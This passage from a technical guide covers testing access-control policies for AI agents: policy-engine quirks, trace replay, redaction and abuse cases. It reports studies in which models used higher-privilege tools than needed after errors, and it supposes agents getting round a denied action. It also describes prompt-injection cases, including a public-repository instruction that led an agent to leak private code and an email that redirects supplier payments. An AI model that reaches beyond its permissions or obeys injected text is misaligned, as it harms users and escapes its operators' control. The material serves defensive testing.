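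Permissions can also change unnoticed when a username is reused. Cedar's security guide describes an employee, Alice, who leaves an organization while rules that mention `User::"alice"` remain in place. If a new employee named Alice gets the same username, she also gets the old permissions. A scenario about `User::"alice"` cannot detect the problem because both employees have the same identifier in the policy. The guide recommends identifiers that nobody can reuse, such as long random strings.

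### Conditions that cannot be evaluated

A rule may depend on information that a particular request lacks. Policy engines handle this differently, and some of their choices are surprising.

When Cedar evaluates a rule, the result is true, false or an error. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine skips any rule that produces an error. If the skipped rule was a prohibition, Cedar can allow a request that the rule would have denied.

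Ian Mckay's blog post, One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), works through such a case. One rule permits connections to all endpoints. A second forbids connections to the admin endpoint unless the request's context contains `viaAdminNetwork` with the value true. A reviewer would naturally write three scenarios:

- A connection to an ordinary endpoint should go through.
- A connection to the admin endpoint with `viaAdminNetwork` set to true should go through.
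- A connection to the admin endpoint with `viaAdminNetwork` set to false should fail.

All three pass, but the application in Mckay's example never sends false. It leaves the field out when a call comes from outside the admin network. The prohibition then produces an error, so the engine skips it, and the general permission lets the call through to the admin endpoint. An application that used to send false could develop this fault if a programmer tidied the code by dropping fields with no positive value.

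Cedar's designers chose to skip rules that produce errors. They considered denying the whole request instead, but then one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could suddenly stop an application altogether. The engine reports the errors alongside its decision, so an application can check for them and refuse the request. Skipping is still the only mode in Cedar's source code for version 4.11.0.

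Cedar's validator can catch the mistake before deployment. If the team describes the expected data in a schema and marks `viaAdminNetwork` as optional, the validator flags any rule that reads the field without first checking that it exists. The schema must be accurate, because according to Cedar's guide, validation rules out such errors only for requests and data that match it.

Skipping a rule that grants permission leaves too little permission instead. Mckay describes a rule that permits logins from the primary site, or from anywhere for an emergency account. The second half misspells an attribute as `isBreakGlasEntity`, with an "s" missing. On the primary site the first half is true, so the engine never evaluates the second, and every login scenario from there passes. When the primary site is down and someone needs the emergency account, the misspelled attribute causes an error and the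 login fails.

Other engines treat a missing field as an ordinary non-match. In Microsoft's specification, a condition on a missing field is false, whatever the comparison. The engine denies a request when it hits an unexpected exception, but a missing field does not count as one. AWS also treats most conditions on a missing field as false, but it treats negative ones, such as "is not like", as true.

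Suppose a rule denies an action if the caller's identifier is anything other than "admin", and a request has no identifier. Under AWS's logic, the condition is true, so the rule denies the request. Under Microsoft's, the condition is false, so the rule has no effect and the request goes through if the default is allow. Scenarios with the identifiers "admin" and "guest" would give the same results in both systems. A team that moved its rules from one system to the other could therefore see every scenario pass without learning that anonymous requests were now treated differently.

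### Actions that never reach the policy

All of this assumes that an enforcement point requests a decision from the policy, which requires someone to write the code that does so. According to Cedar's documentation, the application needs to call the engine each time a user wants to act on a protected resource. Nothing in a policy file can force the application to make that call.

In TinyTodo, the function that fetches a list first calls the engine and stops if the engine denies the request. Suppose a developer adds a service that exports lists as spreadsheets and forgets this call. Aaron can now export lists that he may not read. Every scenario still passes, including "Aaron may not export Andrew's list", because the policy would deny that request if the service sent it to the engine. Here d(q) is deny, but the effective permission is allow. Microsoft describes a banking agent with a similar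 gap.

An enforcement point may also check only some of a tool's effects. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents in which developers declare the effects of each tool. When the researchers registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, the system correctly applied the policy to the declared effects and allowed the call, which also performed an undeclared deletion.

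The description of a request may be unreliable. In Microsoft's toolkit, a framework adapter supplies the context for each decision. The specification warns that an agent under an attacker's control could alter this context if it shares a process with the adapter. For high-security uses, it recommends a separate process or signed fields. A scenario test supplies the context itself, so it always describes the request accurately.

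### Permissions that are used up

Some permissions allow an action only a limited number of times. Agenra gives an example in which broadening a permission blocks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one.

An agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. It has two grants, in this order:

1. Delete B, once.
2. Delete A, once.

For each call, the engine finds the first grant in the list that covers the object and has a use left, and deducts one use from it. If no such grant exists, it denies the call. Now someone widens the first grant to cover A or B, still for a single use, and leaves the second grant unchanged.

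| Calls, in order | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | allow | allow |
| B | allow | allow |
| B, then A | allow both | allow both |
| A, then B | allow both | allow A, deny B |
| A, then A again | allow the first, deny the second | allow both |

Before the change, the agent can delete A and then B. The call for A skips the first grant, which covers only B, and uses the second. The call for B then uses the first. After the change, the call for A uses the first grant, because that grant now covers A and comes first in the list. When the call for B arrives, the first grant is used up and the second covers only A, so the engine denies the call.

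Deleting A twice, by contrast, works only after the change. Before the change, the first call uses up the only grant that covers A, so the second call fails. After the change, the first call uses the widened grant, leaving the grant for A for the second call.

A reviewer who tests single requests sees no difference, because each scenario starts with unused grants and both versions allow A and allow B. One complete run may not reveal the change either, since deleting B and then A succeeds in both versions. Only a scenario with A first, followed by either object, reveals it. The edit causes a shortfall on one sequence and an excess on another.

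When grants have limited uses, making one broader can cause a later call to be denied, because an earlier call can now use up the grant that the later one needs. This can't happen if grants never run out and a request needs only one grant that covers it. Under those conditions, a broader grant can turn denials into permissions but never the reverse, so a reviewer can check it for excess access without worrying about lost access.

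Failed calls make this worse. Agenra uses up a grant before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. After the change, an agent whose first attempt to delete A fails can use the second grant to retry, which leaves none for B. Before the change, the retry would have been denied, but the agent would still have had a grant for B.

Choosing grants more cleverly would only partly fix this example. The engine could reserve the widened grant for B when both deletions arrive in one batch, but it would still allow A twice unless the policy also limited each object separately. When calls arrive one by one, no method can get every case right. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues show this with an argument they trace to Barth and Mitchell's work on digital-rights licenses. Suppose one grant covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each works once. The sequence "A then B" is possible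 if A uses the second grant, and "A then C" is possible if A uses the first. The next call is still unknown when the call for A arrives, so either choice of grant rules out one of the two sequences. Agenra therefore compares whole sequences under the old and new grants when someone revises a policy's grants.

### Why unused permissions matter for agents

People and programs hold many permissions they never use. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They observe that excess permissions persist because most holders never use them.

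Agents differ because they choose their tools while they work. The same paper describes a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub, the code-hosting site, using a common type of broad access token. The agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository the user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. The rest are available to anyone who can slip an instruction into what the agent reads. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository got an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

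No attacker is necessary, though. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use more powerful tools than a task requires. Its 544 simulated scenarios cover eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, since an agent might otherwise have had a good reason to pick a more powerful tool.

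In one scenario, the user asks the agent to record a new manager for an employee. Three tools make the change through the normal personnel system, with its validation and notifications. Of the other three, one writes directly to the employee database and another uses master credentials to update every corporate directory.

The simulation makes the lower-privilege tools fail with a temporary error, such as a service down for maintenance. The agent has five turns, and can retry, try another tool or stop. Yang and colleagues count a case as over-privileged if the agent calls a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one it has.

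Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models with downloadable weights. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Much of this behavior came after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

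These percentages do not predict how often deployed agents overreach, because every scenario has a demanding combination of unnecessary powerful tools and repeated errors, and the models are no longer the newest. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out that the measure is also lenient in one respect. It does not count an agent that turns to a powerful tool after each of the other three has failed once, although a second call to any of them would have succeeded.

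Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description giving its level of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. In the model that improved most, the note halved over-privileged choices, a drop of 19.3 percentage points. A note in the same format about response times had no such effect, so the models were reacting to the information about privilege. On most models, however, the note alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the other tools had failed. The note and an instruction to prefer low privileges together raised the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool on seven of the eight models. The best result was 51.1%, up from 18.8%, so almost half of that model's tasks still failed or involved a powerful tool the agent did not need.

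The agent had permission to call every tool in these experiments. A policy that denied the three powerful ones would have prevented every over-privileged choice, regardless of the model's tendencies. Silent widening is therefore a practical concern. When a server adds `export_customers` under a policy that allows new tools by default, the agent's software receives the new definition along with the others, and the model may pick that tool the next time a narrower one returns an error.

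## Replaying redacted production traces

In the examples above, scenarios kept passing because nobody had listed the requests that changed. Logs can supply such a list, because many enforcement points record each request an agent makes and the decision on it. A log of this kind from the live system is called a production trace. In trace replay, a team runs the logged requests through both the current policy and a proposed one, then examines every request for which the decisions differ.

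Logged requests can include file paths, arguments and combinations of tools that no reviewer would have thought of, but a log contains only what somebody tried. It may also contain customers' names, addresses and passwords, so a team usually has to redact it before using it as test data, and redaction can change the policy's decisions.

### How a replay works

A typical replay has five steps:

1. Collect the requests that the enforcement points logged over a fixed period, such as the last 90 days.
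2. Remove duplicates. If the policy ignores history, 10,000 identical requests to read one file need only one test.
3. Redact personal data and secrets.
4. Evaluate each request under the current policy and again under the proposed one, without carrying out the action. Replaying a call to `delete_database` deletes nothing.
5. Report every request whose decision differs, so that a person can judge whether the difference is what the organization wants.

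ai-tool-guard's *Simulation & Testing* describes a simple tool for the fourth step, made for AI agents. Each record contains the name of the tool, the arguments and, optionally, attributes of the user, and a function runs these records through the policy rules without executing any tools.

Replay doesn't require anyone to specify expected decisions in advance, so reviewers need to check only the requests whose decision changed. However, it compares the proposed policy with the current policy, not with what the organization intends. If both policies wrongly let contractors read payroll records, the error will not appear in the report.

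A log is also the best source for the random sample that the 3/n limit on the failure rate requires, though somebody has to check each sampled decision by hand, and the limit then applies to past traffic. The sample has to come from the log before step two removes the duplicates, because afterwards a request that the agent makes every minute counts no more than one it made once.

### Why the old policy runs again

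The log contains a decision for each request, but that decision comes from the policy in force on the day of the request. The policy may have changed several times since, so it is still worth running the current one on each request.

Suppose the log contains two requests from July. The policy allowed a contractor to read the payroll table and denied an analyst's attempt to export a report. In August an administrator changed the policy to reverse both decisions. In September somebody proposes an edit that would accidentally restore the block on analysts exporting reports.

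| Request | Recorded in July | Current policy | Proposed policy | Proposal compared with the log | Proposal compared with the current policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor reads payroll | allow | deny | deny | access lost | no change |
| Analyst exports a report | deny | allow | deny | no change | access lost |

Comparing the proposal with the log gives the wrong result on both rows. It attributes August's decision about contractors to the proposed edit and misses the access that analysts are about to lose. If both runs also use the same stored facts, such as today's group memberships, any difference between them must come from the proposed edit.

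### Simulators at Uber and Google

Uber described its simulator in September 2025. Before then, an employee had accidentally changed the policy of an important gateway service, which stopped Uber Eats customers from modifying their orders. As a safeguard, Uber rolled out policy changes to one part of the network at a time, but it found that a bad policy could still reach the whole network if its rollback triggers were misconfigured or the relevant traffic didn't occur during the rollout.

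Uber's employees edit policies through a central portal. When an edit removes a grant of access, the portal starts a simulation in the background. It builds two copies of the decision engine, one with the current policies and one with the proposed edit, and runs the logged requests through both. About 30 seconds later, the employee gets a report of which requests would get a different decision, and the reviewer sees the same report next to the edit. A reviewer can also simulate several pending edits together, which helps with conflicts that appear only when two policies apply together.

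Removals make up about 10% of the policy changes that employees make by hand. Uber acknowledges that many of the other 90% could grant more access than the author intended, but the automatic run covers only the removals.

The simulator uses 90 days of logs for rules about which service may contact which, and 30 days for finer rules about single endpoints or business objects. For the finer rules, Uber keeps only the actor, action and resource from each log entry and stores each distinct combination once, so that the simulator can answer within a minute. This discards the time and frequency of requests and the rest of their context, so the simulator could not test a rule that allows transfers only in office hours or one that sets a limit of ten calls. As of the 2025 post, the simulator also did not support rules based on attributes, because the service that runs it may have no access to the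 systems that store them. The rule about photos tagged "Private" in the Cedar example is based on an attribute.

Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a similar tool for customers. The tool fetches up to 90 days of access attempts, replays them under the current and the proposed policy, and lists the attempts whose results differ. Google presents it mainly as a way to make sure nobody loses access they need.

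The simulator can replay at most 5,000 log entries, and the simulation fails if the project or organization has more than that for the 90 days. A project that averages 56 entries a day exceeds the limit, and the agent with 10,000 requests a day from the earlier example would reach it in half a day. The simulator also covers only some types of resource in six of Google's services. It doesn't cover AI Platform models, for example.

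Google's simulator cannot evaluate conditions attached to a grant, so it gives the result as "unknown" and states the reason. If someone has access now and the proposed result is unknown, the report lists the access as "potentially revoked". This is more useful than leaving the request out, because it shows the reviewer where to look by hand. The simulator does not report one kind of lost access that could matter for agents. A user can create a short-lived token with only some of their permissions and give it to another program, which loses its access if an administrator takes the underlying role away from the user.

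### An experiment with five real systems

*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a configuration change's effect replay detects. The paper's tool, ACtest, runs a real web application under the old and new configurations, on production data that the test can read but not modify. It reports the requests that the old configuration denied and the new one allows, and the reverse. Because even a small edit can affect thousands of files, ACtest groups the results by features such as directory, file type and user group.

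The researchers collected the configuration, data and access logs of five working systems: part of Wikipedia, a company's web proxy, and the websites of a university course, a research center and a research group. They then injected random changes that allowed or blocked files, web addresses, visitors' IP addresses or page edits. The targets of these changes made up 10% of each system's resources. Replaying the logs gave very uneven results:

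| System | Affected requests | Found by replay | What the log covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia (part) | 930 | 739 (about 80%) | 18 years, with requests for most pages |
| Course website | 303 | 242 (about 80%) | 1 year, on a site about that year's classes |
| Research center | 710 | 106 (15%) | few requests for the many obsolete pages |
| Research group | 178 | 19 (11%) | few requests for the many obsolete pages |
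| Company proxy | 4,861 | 0 | 1.4 days |

How much of a site was in use during the logged period mattered as much as the length of the log. One year of logs from the course website did as well as 18 years from Wikipedia, because nearly everything on the site was in use that year. The research center and the research group had many old pages that nobody had modified in five years and that visitors rarely opened, so their logs lacked most of the affected requests. The company's proxy decides by IP address, and none of the 4,861 affected requests occurred in a day and a half of traffic, so a reviewer of that change would have received an empty report.

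ACtest can also generate requests. An administrator specifies the subjects (such as a table of users), the objects (such as a directory of files) and the actions, and the tool tests every combination. This method found every affected request in all five systems. It took less than ten minutes on four of them and 1.2 hours on Wikipedia.

The 100% depends on a complete list of subjects, objects and actions, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers chose the changes in the experiment from resources they could list, so a full set of combinations was almost bound to include every affected request. The result confirms that the tool evaluates those requests correctly, but the experiment did not measure how often administrators forget to list a directory or a group of users. For an agent, the list would also have to include each tool's arguments, many of which are free text, and Xiang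 and colleagues leave the problem of generating request parameters to future work.

They advise replaying logs when people actively use the resources and the logs are complete, and generating requests otherwise. A newly deployed agent's log is more like the company's than Wikipedia's.

### Access lost and access gained

A replay is much better at finding a shortfall than an excess. Write L for the set of logged requests. Of all the requests that a change affects, a replay can report only

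- the losses in L, which the old policy allowed and the new one denies
- the gains in L, which the old policy denied and the new one allows.

If an agent sends email every day and a change blocks email, the log will contain many requests that the change would deny. But an action that a change would newly allow appears in the log only if somebody attempted it while the policy still denied it, and people seldom keep attempting actions they know are blocked. The experiment by Xiang and colleagues included changes in both directions, but the results don't separate them, so they don't measure this difference.

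In the example with 20 possible requests, replaying a log that contains only employees' requests would not reveal the rule that lets contractors do anything in staging, just as the scenarios did not. But it would immediately reveal a change that removes employees' access to email in production. The `export_customers` tool from the previous section is even harder to check this way, because a log recorded before the tool existed cannot contain a call to it.

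Replaying traces does reveal some gains in access. Google's simulator has an "access gained" category for attempts that the current policy would deny but the new one would allow. A log of a confused or attacked agent may contain many such attempts, which makes its denied requests more useful for a review than its allowed ones, but a team that stores only successful calls won't have them.

A replay can also miss the loss of a permission, because so much access goes unused. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024), based on the clouds of customers who use its permission-management product, found that 209 million users and programs had 51,000 permissions in 2023. That figure must count kinds of permission, since it is so much smaller than the number of users and programs. They used 2% of these permissions, and Microsoft considered half of the 51,000 high-risk.

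Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), written with the security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers' accounts in business applications. The workers used 4% of their 3.6 billion permissions within 90 days. Both reports come from companies that sell products for managing access or protecting data, and they count permissions in different ways, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Excess privileges have also been found in a different kind of system. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed.

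Oso measured permission use over 90 days, the same period that Google's simulator uses. In organizations like the ones it studied, a 90-day log would show no use of 96% of permissions, and a change that removed any of those would produce an empty report. That is mostly good, since security teams want to remove unused access. But some rarely used access matters a great deal, such as access for an annual tax export or the emergency account that someone needs when the primary site is down.

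For this reason, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends two kinds of review for agents. Software compares each agent's permissions with its activity log and lists any unused permissions. People then check, among other things, whether upcoming work will need any of these, which cannot be determined from a log.

### Agents respond to the decision

An agent reads the result of each call before choosing the next, so the requests in the log depend partly on which earlier calls the old policy allowed.

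Suppose an agent had to tell a customer about a delay. It searched the documents, called `send_email` and finished. If a proposed policy denies `send_email`, the replay correctly shows that one change, but it can't show what the agent would have done after the denial. The agent might have stopped, or it might have posted the customer's details through `send_slack_message`, which the policy allows. That call is not in the log because the email went through. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents often turned to a more powerful tool after an error, so such workarounds are a realistic concern.

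When a proposed policy allows a call that the old one denied, the log records only what the agent did after the denial. Replaying the trace can show that the call would now succeed, but not what the agent would do with the result. If the call reads a customer database, the agent's next request might send that data somewhere, and no replay of the old trace will include that request.

A replay is therefore most reliable for single requests, or for sequences up to the first changed decision. Everything logged after that point comes from a run that the new policy would have interrupted. To find out what the agent would do next, a team has to run the agent under the new policy, preferably with simulated tools. The new run may also differ from the recorded one because a language model does not always choose the same action twice.

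Most replays also omit a human reviewer's answer. In the next example's format, a request that goes to a person ends with the decision "approve", and the test doesn't record whether that person said yes.

### How redaction changes decisions

*Claw Patrol* introduces an open-source firewall from Deno, a software company that uses agents to help run its production services. The firewall checks the agents' requests to systems such as GitHub or a database. It can save a logged request as a fixture, a small file with the request, the decision and the name of the rule that produced it. A test command then runs a folder of fixtures against a policy and lists every mismatch.

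The command compares the policy's decision with the recorded one and does not run the old policy alongside. To avoid relying on outdated decisions, Deno's *Testing* instead has the team run the fixtures against the current policy first, expecting no mismatches, and only then edit the policy and run them again. The fixture also names the rule, so a test can fail when a different rule produces the same decision.

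Claw Patrol replaces the values of `Authorization`, `Cookie`, `X-Api-Key` and similar web request headers with `***` before storing them. It does not redact the request body, where an agent that sends email would put the recipient and the text. Deno tells users to review fixture files before adding them to a shared code repository, so anyone who finds personal data in them has to remove it by hand or with another tool.

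Suppose a colleague has replaced every recipient in the email traces with `***`, and we replay the traces against two policies for outgoing email. The first blocks mail to a competitor and, like Claw Patrol by default, allows anything that no rule matches. The second allows mail within the company and denies the rest.

| Recipient | Policy A: deny `@rival.example`, otherwise allow | Policy B: allow `@firm.example`, otherwise deny |
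| --- | --- | --- |
| `jo@rival.example` | deny | deny |
| the same request after redaction | **allow** | deny |
| `ana@firm.example` | allow | allow |
| the same request after redaction | allow | **deny** |

Under policy A, redaction turns a denial into an allow. The text `***` does not end in `@rival.example`, so the rule doesn't match and the default applies. Under policy B, redaction turns an allow into a denial, because `***` does not end in `@firm.example` either and the default applies again.

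Running both versions of the policy does not help here, and can even hide the error. Suppose someone proposes deleting the competitor rule from policy A. The decision on the real request to Jo would change from deny to allow, but both versions allow the redacted request, so the replay shows no difference. The deletion would let the agent write to a competitor, which the logged request would have revealed if it had not been redacted.

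Replay can also raise false alarms. If the proposal adds a rule to policy A that denies every recipient outside `@firm.example`, Ana's email should still go through. But the redacted log doesn't include her domain, so the replay reports that she would lose access.

Sometimes a rule looks for the very text that redaction removes. One condition in Deno's *Rules* checks whether a request's body contains the words "BEGIN PRIVATE KEY", which mark the start of a secret encryption key. A policy might use it to stop an agent from sending such a key to an outside service. Any good redaction tool would delete the key along with that first line, so the replayed request would no longer match the condition and the policy would allow it.

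Deleting a field can have a different effect from masking it. According to Deno, the test command gives missing fields an empty value, so rules that match on them return false. This is true of a condition such as "the path is `/v1/refunds`", but many conditions contain a "not", and an empty value can make those true. One of Deno's sample rules for Kubernetes, a system that runs software in units called pods, denies changes to any resource whose name does not begin with `debug-`, except for a few kinds of operation. A later rule allows the agent to create debug pods. Suppose the log contains an allowed request to create `debug-smith`, and someone deletes the name because Smith is a customer. An empty name does not begin with `debug-`, so the first rule now denies the request, unless the test command treats missing fields in negated conditions differently.

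The live system is stricter about information it can't inspect. Claw Patrol inspects at most the first mebibyte (about a million characters) of a request's body. If the body is longer and the policy reaches a rule that reads it, the firewall denies the request, because the uninspected part might contain something the rule forbids. The fixture format has no field to record that a body was too long. If someone shortens a huge body to keep the file small, the test presumably evaluates the remaining text and could allow a request that the live firewall denied.

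### Checking for damage

A team can detect some of this damage before comparing policies by replaying the redacted requests with the same policy and stored facts that produced the recorded decisions. If the policy is deterministic, every decision should match, and a mismatch means that redaction or some other loss of data has changed the request. In the example with policy A, the recorded decision for Jo is "deny", but the replay returns "allow". Claw Patrol's first run, which should give no mismatches, does this check if the team redacts the fixtures beforehand.

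Redaction can also make different requests look identical, such as an email to Jo and an email to Ana. If two redacted records match except for their recorded decisions, and the policy and stored facts were the same for both, then either the decision depends on earlier requests or redaction has removed something that the policy reads. Removing duplicates before checking for such pairs would destroy this evidence.

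Neither check covers rules that don't exist yet. If the current policy ignores recipients, a log with every recipient masked will replay perfectly, but the company cannot use that log to test its first proposed rule about recipients.

### Redaction that keeps the decision

Better redaction is possible because a policy usually reads only a few features of each value. Let c₁, …, cₖ be all the conditions in the current and the proposed policy, and r(q) the redacted version of a request q. If

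cⱼ(r(q)) = cⱼ(q) for every j from 1 to k,

and the decisions depend on nothing else, then both policies decide the redacted request exactly as they decide the original. The value `***` breaks this for every condition that was true of the original and is false of three asterisks, or the reverse. There are several ways to do better, each of which preserves something different.

| What replaces `jo@rival.example` | Does the rule about `@rival.example` still work? | Can a test recognize the same recipient again? |
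| --- | --- | --- |
| `***` | no | no |
| a consistent pseudonym: `user17@domain4.example` | only with the same substitution in the policy | yes |
| a derived attribute: "recipient is a competitor" | only if the rule reads this attribute | no |
| a synthetic value: `person@rival.example` | yes | no |

With consistent pseudonyms, the team replaces each value with the same stand-in wherever it occurs. Equal values stay equal, so a rule that lets people read only their own records, or a limit on messages to one recipient, works as before. The team has to make the same substitutions in the policy's text and in any list of users and groups the policy relies on. Pseudonyms work badly for patterns and numbers. A stand-in for the path `/finance/2026/salaries` loses the folder unless the team replaces each part of the path separately, and a stand-in for an amount of money can't be compared with a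 $500 limit. Anyone with the log can also still see everything `user17` did, which may be enough to guess who it is.

Derived attributes go further, because the log then keeps only a fact about the value. Claw Patrol already does this for credentials. A rule can require that the agent used the credential `github_pat`, and the fixture stores that name without exposing the secret token. For database queries, the test command normally works out the operation, tables and functions from the query text, but a fixture may also state them explicitly. A team could therefore replace a customer's name in a query and still record that the agent read the `users` table. A rule that searches the query text for "password" would still need that text.

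However, somebody has to choose which attributes to record before knowing what later rules will need. A log that records only whether a recipient is inside or outside the company is enough for any rule based on that distinction. If the organization later decides to allow suppliers and block competitors, the log doesn't show which is which, because both are recorded as "outside".

Synthetic values are the most faithful to a given pair of policies. A program evaluates every condition in both policies on the original value, then constructs a new value with the same answers. For policies A and B, Jo's address ends in `@rival.example` and not in `@firm.example`, so any invented address at `rival.example` gives the same answers. If the program chooses the new value from the k yes-or-no answers alone, that value reveals at most k bits about the original. With the two conditions here, the new values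 could distinguish at most four kinds of recipient, however many people were in the log.

These values reflect only the conditions that the program was given. A third version of the policy may depend on whether the address belongs to a contractor, which has no true answer for an invented person. The team would have to generate new values from the original log, so it needs to store that log securely for as long as it wants to test new policies. It may not be allowed to do so if it redacted the data because of a duty to delete it.

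Testing the proposed policy on live requests avoids the problem. AWS lets customers add a policy to its agent gateway in LOG_ONLY mode. The engine then evaluates the policy on each real request, with every value still in place, and reports the result without affecting the actual decision. The team needs to store only the actual decision, the proposed policy's decision, and enough detail to recognize the request.

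Running a LOG_ONLY policy takes longer than a replay because the team has to wait for requests to arrive. A simulation at Uber covers up to 90 days of traffic in about 30 seconds, while a LOG_ONLY policy needs 90 days to cover the same amount, and an export that runs once a year could take a year to appear. Like a replay, it also misses any added access that the agent doesn't try to use, because neither policy can decide on an action until the agent attempts it.

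## Abuse cases and incident reproductions

A log contains only requests that an agent has already made. To test anything else, a team has to work out which requests matter. It can start from a harm it wants to prevent and write an abuse case, a scenario describing a harmful use of the system that the policy must block. Or it can start from a past failure and write an incident reproduction, a scenario that repeats the requests that led to the failure.

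### From a harm to a list of requests

Software designers often describe a planned system through use cases, which are short accounts of how someone uses it, such as to withdraw cash from a machine. McDermott and Fox (1999) adapted use cases to security analysis in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, where they define an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, an actor or anyone else with a stake in the system.

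McDermott and Fox apply the word "complete" strictly. If an intruder only sees a secret key, they don't yet call it an abuse case, because nobody has used the key to read a message or change any data. It becomes one if the intruder then posts the key on a public website. This strictness is useful when writing abuse cases for agents, because the writer has to follow a chain of requests to its end, and each call in a harmful chain may look fine alone.

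Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, describe the closely related misuse case, a function that the system should not allow. They recommend listing the normal uses first, since a system with no uses has no misuses, and then asking which of those uses an attacker would need. They point out that many threats require little more than the system's normal functions. *Eliciting Security Requirements Through Misuse Activities* (2008) divides the search into smaller steps. For each activity in a use case, the analyst asks how someone could subvert it and then considers which policies would stop that.

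Suppose a company has an agent that reads invoices arriving by email, keeps the supplier records up to date and pays what is due. An abuse case for it could take five steps:

1. Name the harm. A payment meant for a supplier goes to a stranger's bank account.
2. Describe who could cause it. An outsider can send the company email but has no login. The agent reads the email and acts with the permissions of an accounts clerk.
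3. Find the normal functions that the harm needs. The agent can call `update_supplier` and `pay_invoice`.
4. Write out the requests in order. The agent replaces the supplier's bank account with the one in the email, then pays the invoice.
5. State the decision the policy should give on each request.

The fifth step takes some thought, because the company could interrupt the chain in more than one place. Sindre and Opdahl would leave this open for a while. For them, the customer's wish that something should not happen is a requirement, and the way to prevent it is a design decision for later. A scenario file can't wait, because it needs an expected decision for each request. One reasonable choice is this:

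| Request | Expected decision |
| --- | --- |
| Change a supplier's phone number | allow |
| Change a supplier's bank account | ask for approval |
| Pay an invoice to an account that a person has approved | allow |
| Pay an invoice to an account that nobody has approved | deny |

Two of the four scenarios describe ordinary work. Without them, a policy that required approval for every bank account change and denied everything else would pass the tests.

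Trace replay would not test the second and fourth rows if no supplier had changed banks since the company deployed the agent. An abuse case can test both rows on the agent's first day. It can also test a tool that no agent has called yet, such as `export_customers`.

McDermott and Fox treat an abuse case as a family of interactions, because designers don't know in advance where the flaws will be. They draw a tree with the system at the root and the threatened resources at the leaves, and each path is a different way to do the same harm. In their example, an outsider trying to read the exercises in a university's security lab might use a file manager, a debugger, an editor or a command shell. The invoice agent might likewise change a bank account through `update_supplier`, a bulk import or a general database tool, and each route needs its own scenario.

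They suggest using the whole family of abuse cases as test cases, run by a team with the same skills and resources as the attacker. The amateur attacker they describe relies on other people's tools and spends about 24 hours on a target, while the professional has an organization's backing and may spend 90 days. Testing a policy for one day therefore matches the amateur's effort at most.

### Where the author's imagination runs out

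An abuse case contains only the interactions that somebody thought of. McDermott and Fox say they intentionally make their models "ambiguous and incomplete", which keeps the models easy for customers to understand but unfit for high assurance.

Asking people to imagine every possible attack doesn't help much. Dashti and Radomirović (2018), in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, argue that analysts with no better starting point fall back on well-known attacks that would apply to almost any system. They found published examples in which an "overflow attack" threatens a username field. Such attacks are real, but other lists already cover them, and listing them again leaves the system itself unanalyzed.

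They propose starting from what the system is supposed to do. For example, a political party's website lets visitors register and rejects an email address already in use. An outsider can enter a public figure's address, see the error message and conclude that this person has an account and probably sympathizes with the party. A list of famous attacks is unlikely to include this one, but anyone who thinks about the registration rule for a few minutes might find it.

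The site could instead send a message to the address and show the same screen either way. But then a prankster could use the form to send unwanted email to strangers, so the site would also need to limit messages. Safeguards for agents can be abused too, so each one should have its own abuse case. For example, if every change of bank account needs a person's approval, someone could submit fifty false changes and hope that the tired reviewer approves one.

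Checklists help people find threats, but people who use them can still miss many. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students look for threats to a newspaper publishing system with Microsoft's STRIDE method. The analyst draws how data moves through the system, matches each part of the drawing with up to six categories of threat, such as tampering or information disclosure, and then works through a checklist for each match. The students found the method easy to learn but time-consuming, and they overlooked many threats. Professionals might do better, but the students had the checklists and about 50 pages of documentation to work from.

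Older checklists may also predate the ways agents fail. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compares three methods on a system with four processes that use generative AI. Two identified prompt injection as a threat to all four processes, while the third identified it for none. None of the three gave much support for threats related to agentic behavior.

A language model can write more abuse cases than a person would have the patience to write. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes AI agents that produce trees of possible attacks on a system. Models also scored the results, and a judge from a different model family gave ratings within one level of theirs 97.6% of the time. But *ThreatForest* acknowledges that a model evaluating another model's output can share its blind spots. Two judges may therefore agree about every threat on a list without noticing that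 one is missing.

### A generated test of a banking agent

In June 2026, Microsoft released ASSERT, an open-source tool that writes and runs test cases for agents. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, the tool turns a written requirement into an editable list of permitted and forbidden behaviors. It then generates test cases that vary along dimensions the developer chooses, such as task type or user type. It runs these cases against the real agent and records every tool call, and a language model judges the records.

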